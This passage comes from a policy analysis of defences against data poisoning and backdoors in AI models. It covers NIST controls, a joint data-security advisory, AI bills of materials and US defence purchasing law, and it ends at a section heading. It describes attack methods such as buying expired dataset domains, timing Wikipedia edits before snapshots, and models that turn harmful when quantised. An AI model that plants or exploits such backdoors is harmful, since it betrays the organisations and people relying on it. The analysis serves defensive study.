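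This guarantee comes closer than any test to the evidence that an outcome requirement needs, because it holds for triggers nobody has thought of. But Wallace and colleagues used 50 poisoned examples, more than this vote could withstand. The guarantee also applies to one answer at a time, and a closer vote would give less protection. The developer of a large language model would have to train it many times, and Vassilev and colleagues list extending such methods to very large models as an unsolved challenge.

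In federated learning, the server can defend against model poisoning by rejecting updates that look unusual, though attackers can shape theirs to look normal. Supply-chain poisoning is harder to defend against. If the attacker controls the training code or settings, a defender might try to verify the whole training program, as cryptographers verify their protocols, but the randomness in training makes this difficult. Vassilev and colleagues describe making models robust to supply-chain poisoning as a "critical open problem".

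NIST's taxonomy also says that finding poisoned data to filter out of the large text collections used to train language models "may be very difficult". For datasets published as lists of web addresses, it recommends that the publisher also release a hash of each page's content, so that developers can check whether the page has changed. This would stop an attacker who buys a listed domain later, but not one whose poisoned page was already there when the publisher made the list.

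Vassilev and colleagues also cite an attack that exploits quantisation, which means storing a model's weights as less precise numbers. Companies often quantise models so that they run on cheaper hardware. Researchers have built models that appear harmless at full precision but become harmful when quantised in a widely used way. A buyer who scans the original file but runs the quantised version could therefore miss the harmful behaviour.

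Defences are also hard to compare. Vassilev and colleagues complain that the field lacks reliable benchmarks, so published results rest on different assumptions and methods. New defences often look powerful until someone attacks them in a way their designers did not foresee. Standards writers therefore have no accepted scale on which to set a pass mark.

### Treating the model as an untrusted component

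Because buyers may be unable to establish that a model is clean, Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating models as "untrusted system components" and designing applications so that a malicious model could do little damage. This is a way to "control for" an attack, in the language of Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, without first detecting it.

Hu and colleagues poisoned command-line agents so that a trigger made them fetch a script from the attacker's server. A company could, for example, run such an agent on an isolated machine that can reach only a short list of approved addresses. The trigger would still make the agent issue the command, but the download would fail.

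The company can also check this protection without knowing the trigger. It tells the agent to contact an address that is not on the list of allowed addresses and sees whether the connection goes through. This is a big advantage because any competent engineer can test the network this way, even though nobody can tell whether the model has a hidden trigger. The test also works for a buyer who can use the model only through an interface and has no access to its weights.

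The approach works much less well when the harmful output is the same kind of output as the useful one. If a backdoor moves a weak candidate to the top of a ranking, the program has only ranked candidates, so there is no forbidden action to block. The same is true of an assistant that writes insecure code when triggered. Having a person read every application would remove most of the employer's reason for buying the program. The employer could compare the ranking with one from another supplier's model, but this would fail if both models had learned from the same poisoned web pages.

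Treating the model as untrusted also moves work from the supplier to the buyer. The buyer pays for the isolation and the reviewers and gives up some of what the model could do, while the supplier, who may hold the training records and could investigate, has nothing extra to do. A bank can probably manage this, but probably not a small firm that bought a model because it had no engineers.

### The planned control overlays

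NIST's main catalogue of security measures, SP 800-53, contains controls such as "least privilege", which means giving people and programs only the access they need. An overlay adapts a selection of these controls to a particular type of system. In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of its first overlay for AI. It covers predictive models, which classify or score things. One of its two example uses is a program that reads CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and learns from later interviews and hires, much like the ranking program in the recruitment-agency example.

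Further volumes will cover generative AI, agents and AI developers. NIST planned to release the first two documents, an overview and the predictive overlay, for public comment by June 2026 and to complete the series in 2027. In late October, the latest text on the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was still the January outline.

NIST drafted AI-specific text for 11 controls in the outline, and the word "poisoning" appears in that text for only one of them. Each control also lists the attacks from the taxonomy that it addresses. None of the 11 lists either of the two identifiers for backdoor poisoning, but some list data poisoning, targeted poisoning or model poisoning, which partly overlap with it.

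A few of the matches look odd. The control that mentions poisoning has only the identifier for model extraction, in which an attacker tries to copy a model by querying it. Another control, on the quality of training data and algorithms, has only the identifier for evasion, in which an attacker disguises an input. An organisation that searched by the poisoning identifiers would miss both controls.

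None of the 11 drafts changes what a control requires. NIST changed only the explanatory discussion and, in one case, filled in a blank for how often to scan for vulnerabilities: at deployment, after significant changes to the model and at intervals the organisation chooses. NIST mostly tells organisations to "consider" things.

This is an early outline, and NIST describes its list as incomplete and names 48 more controls that it may include. Of these, the three that would probably help most against a poisoned model from a supplier are provenance, component authenticity, and software and information integrity, but so far the outline gives only their titles.

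### What an assessor could accept as evidence

The outline has no assessment procedures, so readers have to infer from the wording what evidence would be acceptable. Assessors of SP 800-53 controls generally read documents, interview staff and run tests. Three of the drafted controls show how much assessors would learn about the ranking program from these methods.

| Control | Draft wording | Evidence an assessor could accept |
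|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling and vulnerability analyses, SA-11(02) | Developers "track the vulnerabilities associated with the model, data sets, and tools" | A dated threat model that includes poisoning, and a list of vulnerabilities that the developer has kept up to date |
| Quality metrics, SA-15(01) | Metrics can serve as "benchmarks for resilience against known attack types" | A written threshold, the test results and the decision to deploy |
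| Automated monitoring, SI-04(02) | Automated methods identify "attempts to subvert the model (i.e., poisoning, evasion)" | Alert settings, past alerts and a successful trial |

For the first control, NIST assumes that the methods are the same whether the organisation trained the model or bought it from a vendor. An assessor would therefore want to see both the vendor's analysis and the buyer's. The outline does not explain what should happen if the vendor refuses to share its analysis. The buyer could list "supplier may have poisoned the model" in its own threat model, and an assessor might well accept that, although it would not show whether the supplier had poisoned the model.

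The quality control is potentially the strictest, because NIST does not expect organisations to deploy a model that misses its targets, but each organisation sets those targets itself. One employer might plant poisoned CVs, retrain the program and set a limit on how often the trigger may work. Another might only require 90% accuracy on ordinary CVs, which a backdoored program would easily achieve. Both could satisfy an assessor. The phrase "known attack types" also excludes unpublished attacks.

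Monitoring is the easiest of the three to test properly. The assessor could add 200 harmless CVs containing the same unusual phrase to a copy of the training data and wait for an alert. If none arrived, the control would have failed, and a second assessor would get the same result. Monitoring suits a program that keeps learning from new applicants, but it can't help with poison that entered a bought model before the employer started monitoring.

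A trained assessor with access to the organisation's records could therefore verify most of what these controls specify. Voluntary guidance gives the rejected applicants and the organisation's customers no access to those records, so they could not.

### The Cyber AI Profile and SP 800-218A

NIST is also writing a broader guide for managers. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework divides security work into six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and lists outcomes under each. The profile prioritises those outcomes for three situations: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Poisoning falls mainly under securing AI systems.

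The framework uses "outcome" to mean a result of an organisation's security work, rather than a requirement on a finished model, as the term has been used so far. One such outcome is having identified the organisation's vulnerabilities, which a company could achieve by recording that it uses a model of unknown origin. Megas and colleagues leave the detailed measures to the overlays.

NIST published the December 2025 text of the profile as a preliminary draft, to gather opinions before the first full public draft. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), the draft drew more than 1,400 comments. NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May 2026, and the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

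Companies that build models can use SP 800-218A, which adds AI practices to NIST's guidance on secure software development. It could matter more for poisoning than the overlay for predictive AI, because developers can screen training data and the organisations that buy their models usually can't. NIST (2025) planned to map the SP 800-53 controls to the practices in SP 800-218A as part of an overlay for developers, but only if resources allowed. The mapping would let assessors check a developer's practices through the controls that organisations already use for their other systems. No draft of the developers' overlay has appeared.

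### Vassilev's theorem

Besides controls, NIST has put forward a theoretical argument that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop a chatbot from answering forbidden requests. Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist who led the work on the taxonomy, made the argument as sole author of *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025).

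The proof adapts Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev uses a later version based on the lengths of computer programs.

1. Represent the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.
2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text.
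3. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs the prompt *x*". There are only finitely many programs that short, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
4. Now write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some *x*. The program then outputs *x*.
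5. This program is short. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, which is 20 bits when *n* is a million, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. For a large enough *n*, the program is far shorter than *n* bits.
6. If the checker ever accepted such a proof, a program shorter than *n* bits would output a prompt that no program that short can output. That is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts one, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

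Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof. The truth that the checker cannot prove is about the length of programs, and a guardrail doesn't need to know it to block a prompt. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would let no forbidden request through, though it would be useless. To support the conclusion, the argument would have to show that any guardrail that lets useful prompts through must also let some harmful ones through.

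Real systems also limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for this case, and notes that there are still too many prompts to test them all with the resources on Earth. This practical limit on testing is convincing without relying on Gödel.

The conclusion may well be right anyway. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a more directly relevant result, that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompts will bring that behaviour out. They infer that organisations may need more than adversarial testing, but still recommend such testing because it makes attacks harder.

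After the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the theorem, NIST explained its practical implications in a June 2026 article, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*. In it, Vassilev recommends replacing "one and done" security with red teams that constantly look for new adversarial prompts, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. The article does not discuss certification, but the case against "one and done" security would also apply to a certificate that an organisation earns once and never renews.

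### How far the theorem applies to backdoors

The theorem covers prompts that a policy forbids. A backdoor's trigger may be an acceptable prompt, such as one that mentions the year 2024, and nobody would have a reason to forbid it before discovering what it does. So even a perfect guardrail of the kind Vassilev describes could let the trigger through.

Vassilev counts the cleaning of training data among the guardrails. Because documents, like prompts, are strings of text, one could rerun the proof with poisoned documents in place of forbidden prompts. The result would have the same gap, since a filter can discard a document without computing the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

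Defenders also need to know different things about adversarial prompts and backdoors. With adversarial prompts, they can reasonably assume that every chatbot has weaknesses and keep looking for them. But a particular model may have no backdoor, and the buyer wants to know whether this one does. The theorem doesn't help determine that. The cryptographic constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues are much more relevant to the buyer's problem, as is the result of Khaddaj and colleagues that a backdoor looks like any other feature unless the defender assumes something about it.

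Vassilev's recommendations apply to backdoors better than the theorem does, but unevenly. Red teams are good at finding prompts that get a model to break its rules, partly because many different prompts will work. They would be much less likely to guess a backdoor's trigger. Updating the guardrails would block a trigger once somebody had found it, but the attacker might need only one attack.

The economic argument doesn't apply to a planted backdoor. Making exploits expensive to find deters attackers who have to look for them. Someone who planted a backdoor already has the exploit, so only the defender bears the cost of searching.

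Limiting the damage applies to backdoors as much as to prompts, and means treating the model as an untrusted component. Repeated checking is also useful, though for a different reason from the one Vassilev gives. A model's weights don't change on their own, so scanning the same file with the same tool every month mostly repeats the first result. Rescanning makes sense when a better detector comes out, or when the company has fine-tuned or quantised the model. A buyer who has the weights can do this for as long as it uses the model, but a buyer with only an interface depends on the supplier to do it and may not know when the supplier has replaced the model.

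## The joint advisory on AI data security

NIST's draft controls leave each organisation to decide what evidence it wants about training data. *AI Data Security*, a joint information sheet published in May 2025, gives more specific advice. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

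The advisory is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The NSA (2025) encouraged them to adopt the practices when it announced the advisory, but adoption is voluntary. Many of these organisations probably buy their models, and a buyer that never sees the training data can't carry out most of the advice itself. It can only use the advice to question its suppliers or to set contract terms for them.

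### Ledgers, hashes and signatures

Seven of the ten recommended practices are general security measures: using trusted computing infrastructure, classifying data and restricting access to it, encrypting it, storing it securely, protecting privacy, deleting old data properly and reassessing the risks regularly. Some of these indirectly help against poisoning by keeping intruders from reaching the training data. The other three concern where data came from and whether anyone has altered it.

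The agencies recommend using reliable sources and recording the data's origin and later movements in a signed database with an append-only ledger. People can add entries to the ledger but cannot remove or rewrite old ones. If an employee replaces a document, the ledger shows both versions. This is meant to prevent any single person or organisation from altering the data without leaving a trace.

The advisory also recommends checking the data's hash after storage or transfer. The original data should carry a digital signature, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. This applies to fine-tuning data and human feedback too.

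The advisory recommends that developers check the database's certificate whenever a training run uses the database. If the check fails, they should stop the run and examine the whole database for changes. This recommendation would be easy to audit, because an auditor could alter one record in a test copy and see whether training stops.

### Attacks on web data

The agencies' figures on web data come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, in which Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied whether an outsider could get poisoned examples into widely used datasets.

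In split-view poisoning, the first attack Carlini and colleagues describe, an attacker buys expired domains from a dataset's list of web addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests these domains received, returning an error instead of an image. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

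They also trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model misclassified the image they had chosen 60% of the time. They searched two of the datasets and found no signs that anyone had already used the attack.

To prevent split-view poisoning, the agencies recommend publishing hashes, as NIST's taxonomy does, and discarding any download that doesn't match. This works, but Carlini and colleagues show that it can also discard usable data. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, even though websites often resize or re-encode images for harmless reasons. The check also works only if people run it, and nearly all the popular download scripts for two older face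 datasets that came with hashes didn't check them.

The second attack, frontrunning, exploits the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. The snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before it copies a page. Volunteers may revert the edit within the hour, but it stays in the snapshot permanently. The agencies repeat an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Carlini and colleagues calculated this from the English edition's edit history, without making any edits, and expect that blocks and edit limits would keep a real attacker well below it. Their estimates for other languages went up to 25.3%, with the same caveat.

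The agencies suggest that Wikipedia take its snapshots in random order or hold them back for review. According to Carlini and colleagues, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. The agencies accept that reviewers would still miss subtle edits that look valid.

Data crawled from the open web is even harder to protect, because it has no curator and no original version to hash. The agencies advise trusting an item only if it appears on many sites, for example the same image with the same caption. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the developer would lose most of what appears only once, which includes a lot of text. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it for now. They also warn that a model trained on compromised data is as dangerous as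 the data, but they don't tell buyers to avoid models trained on web crawls, which would rule out most large language models.

### Filtering, extra data and monitoring

To counter maliciously modified data in general, the agencies recommend removing outliers and cleaning the data before every training or fine-tuning run. They also suggest letting several models vote on each answer. Both defences have the limits already described.

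The agencies also suggest adding more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months after the advisory, Souly and colleagues reported that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changes as the amount of clean data grows. Extra clean data may still dilute simple misinformation, but it isn't a reliable defense against backdoors.

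The advice on monitoring has a similar gap, because it relies on changes in a system's performance, and a well-made backdoor causes none until someone uses the trigger. The agencies say that a gradual change probably means that real-world data now differs from the training data, while an abrupt one suggests an attack.

### Certification against "known compromised data"

Near the beginning of the sheet, the agencies say that a successful strategy must ensure that data "is free from malicious, unwanted, and unauthorized content". They advise buyers to ask for a much weaker assurance. Buyers should "strongly consider" requiring dataset and model providers to formally certify that their systems are free from "known compromised data". They should also be cautious about using a large pre-trained model whose developer gives no such assurance.

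The word "known" limits the certificate to what the supplier knows about the data, so it doesn't cover the poison buyers worry about most, which is poison that nobody has noticed. A supplier that never examined its data could sign truthfully, while a more careful supplier that had found 40 suspicious pages and couldn't decide whether they were malicious might hesitate. If buyers treat both certificates as equal, they reward the supplier that didn't examine its data.

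The agencies also don't specify who has to know. For example, a supplier may not have read a security researcher's published warning about a hijacked domain. The agencies don't require the supplier to tell its customers if it discovers poisoned data after signing. The certificate covers only data, so it could be accurate even if someone had altered the model's weights or training code.

The agencies describe filtering as "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods while research is moving so quickly. This is defensible, because an honest supplier can't promise much more. A supplier asked to guarantee that a web-scale dataset contained nothing malicious would have to refuse or sign a guarantee it couldn't know to be true. The agencies do ask curators for a stronger statement, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when published, but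 only to the best of the curator's ability.

The weaker certificate still has some use. If a supplier read the warning about the hijacked domain and trained on its pages anyway, an auditor with the supplier's emails and download logs could prove the certificate false, though a buyer with only the certificate could not.

The sheet also includes a less prominent request that would be more informative for buyers. The agencies write that suppliers should "ideally" attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence that the methods work, such as test results. Suppose a supplier planted 1,000 poisoned documents in a copy of its data and its filter removed 930. The buyer would learn that about 7% of that kind of poison gets through, and an auditor could repeat the test.

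A buyer could also improve the certificate by defining "known" in the contract. The definition could cover everything the supplier found through a listed set of checks and everything published by a certain date. The contract could require the supplier to report later discoveries.

### A signed corpus with 250 poisoned documents

Suppose a curator collects 10 million documents and an attacker wrote 250 of them, enough to plant a simple backdoor in the models Souly and colleagues trained. The curator doesn't notice, computes a hash of every document and signs the list. A developer then downloads the corpus and checks it. All 10 million hashes match, because no document, including the poisoned ones, has changed since the curator hashed it. The signature is also valid, and the ledger gives a correct address and collection time for each document.

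The curator could have had people read some of the documents before signing. A random sample of 10,000 is one document in every thousand, so it has a 99.9% chance of missing any particular document and about a 78% chance (0.999^250) of missing all 250. That leaves a 22% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would require a sample of about 119,000 documents, which would take one person roughly a year of work to read at a minute each.

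Reviewers also have to recognise a poisoned document when they see it. If they recognise half, the 22% chance of finding one falls to 12%, and they would probably recognise fewer of the plausible technical notes that Hu and colleagues wrote. Recognising one would still be valuable, because the curator could then search for others like it, but the review alone would not find the other 249.

Signing works much better against tampering that happens later.

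| Tampering | What the checks show |
|---|---|
| An attacker publishes a poisoned page before the curator collects it | Everything matches |
| An attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before the snapshot | Everything matches |
| An attacker buys a listed domain after the curator has hashed its pages | The hash doesn't match, and the developer discards the page |
| Someone swaps a file in storage after the developer has approved it | The hash doesn't match, and training stops |
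| An employee adds poisoned documents under their own signature | Everything matches, but the ledger names the employee |
| Someone alters the model's weights after training | Nothing, because the checks cover only the data |

The timing of the hash also matters, because if a curator downloads pages again to hash them at release, instead of hashing them when first collected, the signed list could include an attacker's version. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and Carlini and colleagues found that by the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

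If somebody later discovers the attack, the curator can use the ledger to trace the attacker's pages and warn developers who used the corpus. The 250 documents would then be known compromised data, and a supplier that had trained on them could not honestly sign a new certificate for the same model.

### Supply-chain guidance from Australia and its partners

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains five months after the joint advisory. It reissued the guidance in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the UK and the US. According to the list of changes in the Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the new version added advice on quarantining and testing outside data and on testing how models perform.

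The full text, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, acknowledges more plainly that hashes and signatures check data only "against the source" and don't cover changes made before publication, which is the problem with the signed corpus. It also expresses hope that records of every change since a dataset's creation will expose poisoned data early. Such records would help if someone had altered a clean document, but the attacker's 250 documents were malicious from the start, so there would be no change to record.

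The guidance also covers models from other companies in more detail than the 2025 advisory. It describes backdoors explicitly and gives buyers questions to ask their suppliers, such as "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?" It recommends keeping a register of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved, which would stop a supplier's update from being used before anyone has examined it.

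Some of the testing advice is less convincing. The advisory says that unexpected results in performance tests can reveal model poisoning, but by its own definition a backdoored model performs normally until triggered. It also suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use to disrupt some kinds of poisoning. NIST's taxonomy cites backdoors that survived fine-tuning, and models that become harmful only after quantisation, a form of compression. Compressing a model could therefore activate the behaviour the buyer was trying to remove.

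The guidance also overstates the evidence of real attacks. One of its case studies says that joint reporting on AI data security has confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning training data. The 2025 advisory explains how attackers could do this and calls the methods viable threats, but it doesn't describe any confirmed cases.

The UK has mostly relied on its existing documents. Technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) pointed to the government's code of practice and EN 304 223 in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a member of parliament who had asked about data poisoning and supply-chain compromise. Officials were still deciding whether organisations needed further guidance.

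### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that when someone discovers a flaw in one, users can check whether they are affected. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum list of what a bill for an AI system should contain. The list includes a hash of each model, the model's producer and training methods, and a hash and origin for each dataset. The person or company that compiles the bill signs it. The group says the list is not mandatory and that a bill "by itself is not sufficient" to improve security.

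The most useful entry for third-party models is lineage, which records the earlier model that a developer fine-tuned or copied from. Suppose a bank buys a customer-service model that a small company fine-tuned from a public model, itself fine-tuned from another. If researchers found a backdoor in the original, the bank could see from the bill that its own model might have the backdoor too. Without the bill, the bank might not know the original model existed. Like the ledger, the lineage entry helps only after someone has found the backdoor. The G7 list has no separate entry for backdoor tests, although a supplier could report them under security metrics.

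Many companies may be unable to fill in such a bill. *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, by the British firm Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC (2026), reports that 78% of workshop participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey covered only 18 people from 13 organisations, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies updated the minimum contents of bills of materials for all software. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) applies to AI software but adds no entries specific to it, and refers readers to the G7 list. The document lets whoever compiles the bill leave out files that aren't code. A training dataset would normally count as such a file, and model weights arguably would too.

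The update's rule on missing entries would also improve the certificates that the 2025 advisory recommends. The compiler should state whether the missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. A buyer who reads "dataset origin: withheld" knows that the supplier has a record and can ask to see it. If the entry is "unknown", the supplier can't trace its own data, so the buyer has good reason to doubt any certificate the supplier signs about it.

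Like the signature on the corpus, the signature on a bill proves who signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but a false or incomplete list can still carry a valid signature. CISA and its partners leave accuracy and completeness outside the scope of their document. For ordinary software, they suggest analysis tools that can detect components missing from the list. No comparable tool can recover a complete list of training documents from a model's weights, so a buyer who wants to check the entries needs access to the supplier's records. The Australian-led guidance recommends agreeing on security requirements, such as audit rights, with suppliers early and putting them in the contract.

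## US purchasing rules and state laws

Governments buy so much that they can demand more from suppliers than most customers can. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets US defence policy. The Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Defense Department to use this power to protect its AI. Section 1512 covers the department's own policy on AI security, section 1513 what it must require of contractors, and section 1533 how it assesses models.

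### The wording on poisoning and tampering

Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Department of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a security policy for its AI systems. The policy must address threats including "model tampering", "supply chain attacks" and model serialisation attacks, in which a model file runs hidden code when somebody opens it. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring that protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation".

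Section 1512 does not mention data poisoning. Two summaries, the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, list it among the threats section 1512 covers, but the phrase is in section 1513. This may make little difference in practice, since a poisoned model from a supplier would ordinarily count as a supply chain attack.

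*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The supply-chain risks it must cover include "counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", and a separate item covers "adversarial tampering" with AI systems. The framework applies to a system's weights, source code and training methods, the data used to develop it, and the software used to evaluate whether it is trustworthy. Congress didn't limit tampering to acts by "third parties", the term that makes Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act hard to apply to a supplier that plants a backdoor in its own model.

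Congress requires the department to cover these risks but lets it decide how. A framework that required contractors to "consider data poisoning" would arguably be enough. The department must draw on existing documents where it can, including the NIST series that contains the SP 800-53 controls, which leave most choices to the organisation that applies them.

The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, and its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems. Giving priority to capable systems makes good sense against theft, because thieves want the best models, but it fits poisoning less well. An enemy could gain a lot from a backdoor that made a small classifier miss tanks when labeling vehicles in drone footage, even though few thieves would want that classifier. The department could still rank it highly, since the section also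 requires the department to consider the harm that tampering would do.

Congress also told the department to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. A supplier could use this to argue against expensive measures such as retraining a model to test its data filter. But the advocacy group ARI, which campaigned for section 1513, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that purchasing requirements will give vendors a commercial reason to protect their models against theft and poisoned training data.

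### From the framework to a contract

A framework binds contractors only once the department puts it in their contracts. Section 1513 requires the department to amend its purchasing regulations, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), or to "take other similar action". The department must also build the framework as an extension of its existing security schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how well contractors protect sensitive information.

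The requirements will apply to anyone with a department contract to develop, deploy, store or host AI. A company that releases an open model, or a laboratory that licenses its model to a contractor, has no such contract and would have to meet the requirements only if the contractor passed them on. In *AI Supply Chain and Security*, Freshfields expects the new requirements to extend deep into the supply chain, as the existing ones do. That would matter a great deal for poisoning, because a contractor that buys a finished model can't screen its training data.

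The department does not appear to have published a framework or a draft contract clause, and Congress set no deadline for either. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC itself began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 and took years to come into effect.

| What the NDAA requires | Deadline | Who outside the department must hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| A team to oversee model assessment (1533) | 1 June 2026 | Congressional defence committees |
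| A security policy for the whole department (1512) | 16 June 2026 | Nobody |
| An update on contractor requirements (1513) | 16 June 2026 | Congressional defence committees |
| A report on AI security practices (1512) | 31 August 2026 | Armed Services Committees |
| A framework for assessing models (1533) | 1 June 2027 | Congressional defence committees |
| Assessments of major AI systems (1533) | 1 January 2028 | Congressional defence committees |
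| A security framework and contract rule (1513) | None | Contractors, once it is in their contracts |

The first four deadlines have passed. Congress did not require the department to publish any of the four items, so the lack of a public copy would not prove that the department had missed a deadline. Without public copies, though, contractors and outside researchers cannot easily judge the department's progress. The August report would be especially useful to them because it must identify gaps in the department's defences against AI-specific threats and assess the risk from AI that staff use without authorisation, including models from "foreign countries of concern".

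### The suspension of outside assessments

Contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements from a NIST publication, SP 800-171. CMMC was supposed to add an outside check, which the requirements had lacked. From 10 November 2026, its second phase would have made many of these contractors pay an independent assessor to confirm that they met the requirements.

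The department suspended this phase in July. It also began a 60-day review aimed at reducing costs and complexity for smaller contractors (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). By late October, the task force in charge had outlined several short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). During the pause, contractors assess themselves and the government assesses a selected few.

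If the department added poisoning requirements to CMMC under section 1513 now, most contractors would judge their own compliance, as most providers of high-risk systems will under the EU AI Act. The independent assessors have told the department that they are worried about how anyone will prove that contractors follow the rules. Their concern is reasonable, although they have a financial interest in how it is resolved.

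CMMC would need new requirements as well as assessors. Its current requirements are mostly about keeping government information from leaking, whereas poisoned data can enter a model's training set from public web pages. A contractor could meet all 110 requirements and still train a model on 250 poisoned documents, which were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. The consultancy Elevate, in its guide *AI Framework for CMMC*, expects the AI requirements to include adversarial testing and anomaly detection, but the framework that would set those requirements is still in development.

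A false self-assessment can be expensive, though. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover money from a company that lied to get paid, and a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. Freshfields reports a steady run of settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted security requirements in their contracts and failed to meet them. If a contractor falsely reported that it had screened its training data, an engineer there who knew the truth would have both the evidence and a financial reason to come forward. The Act could work well for enforcing a requirement to take certain steps, but it would do little about a backdoor that nobody at the company knows about.

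### Model assessment under section 1533

Section 1533 requires the department itself to assess models. A team led by its chief digital and AI officer must write a standard assessment framework, which the department must then use to assess every "major" AI system by the start of 2028.

Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the framework to include testing procedures, performance standards, security requirements and documentation of how developers built their models. It doesn't mention poisoning or backdoors, or give assessors a right to access the weights or training data. The team may add other elements, such as a search for triggers. Without that search, an assessor could approve a backdoored model because it performed very well in testing.

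The definition of a major system is also narrow. It covers only systems that have at least 500 users a year, support certain military or administrative functions, and are connected to an information system whose failure would do serious harm. A tool that 40 analysts use to choose targets would fall outside the mandatory assessments, however much damage a backdoor in it could do. The department could still assess it voluntarily.

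The framework must also let the department reuse other agencies' assessments. This would save work, but reusing an assessment that did not cover backdoors would not show whether a model has one.

The same Act has separate provisions for the intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. Section 6603 calls for testing standards for common uses of AI, covering qualities such as performance, safety, fairness and trustworthiness. That list does not mention resistance to tampering, though "trustworthiness" could include it.

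A bill now in the Senate would require companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the department who has access to their model weights and training. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the bill (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would also have to report any sabotage of their data or models and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

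These reports would help most against insiders, since a list of everyone who could change the weights is a good place to start an investigation. But like the "known compromised data" certificates in the joint advisory, they could include only sabotage that the company had discovered. The proposal also leaves out smaller suppliers, which may be easier to attack.

### Civilian purchasing

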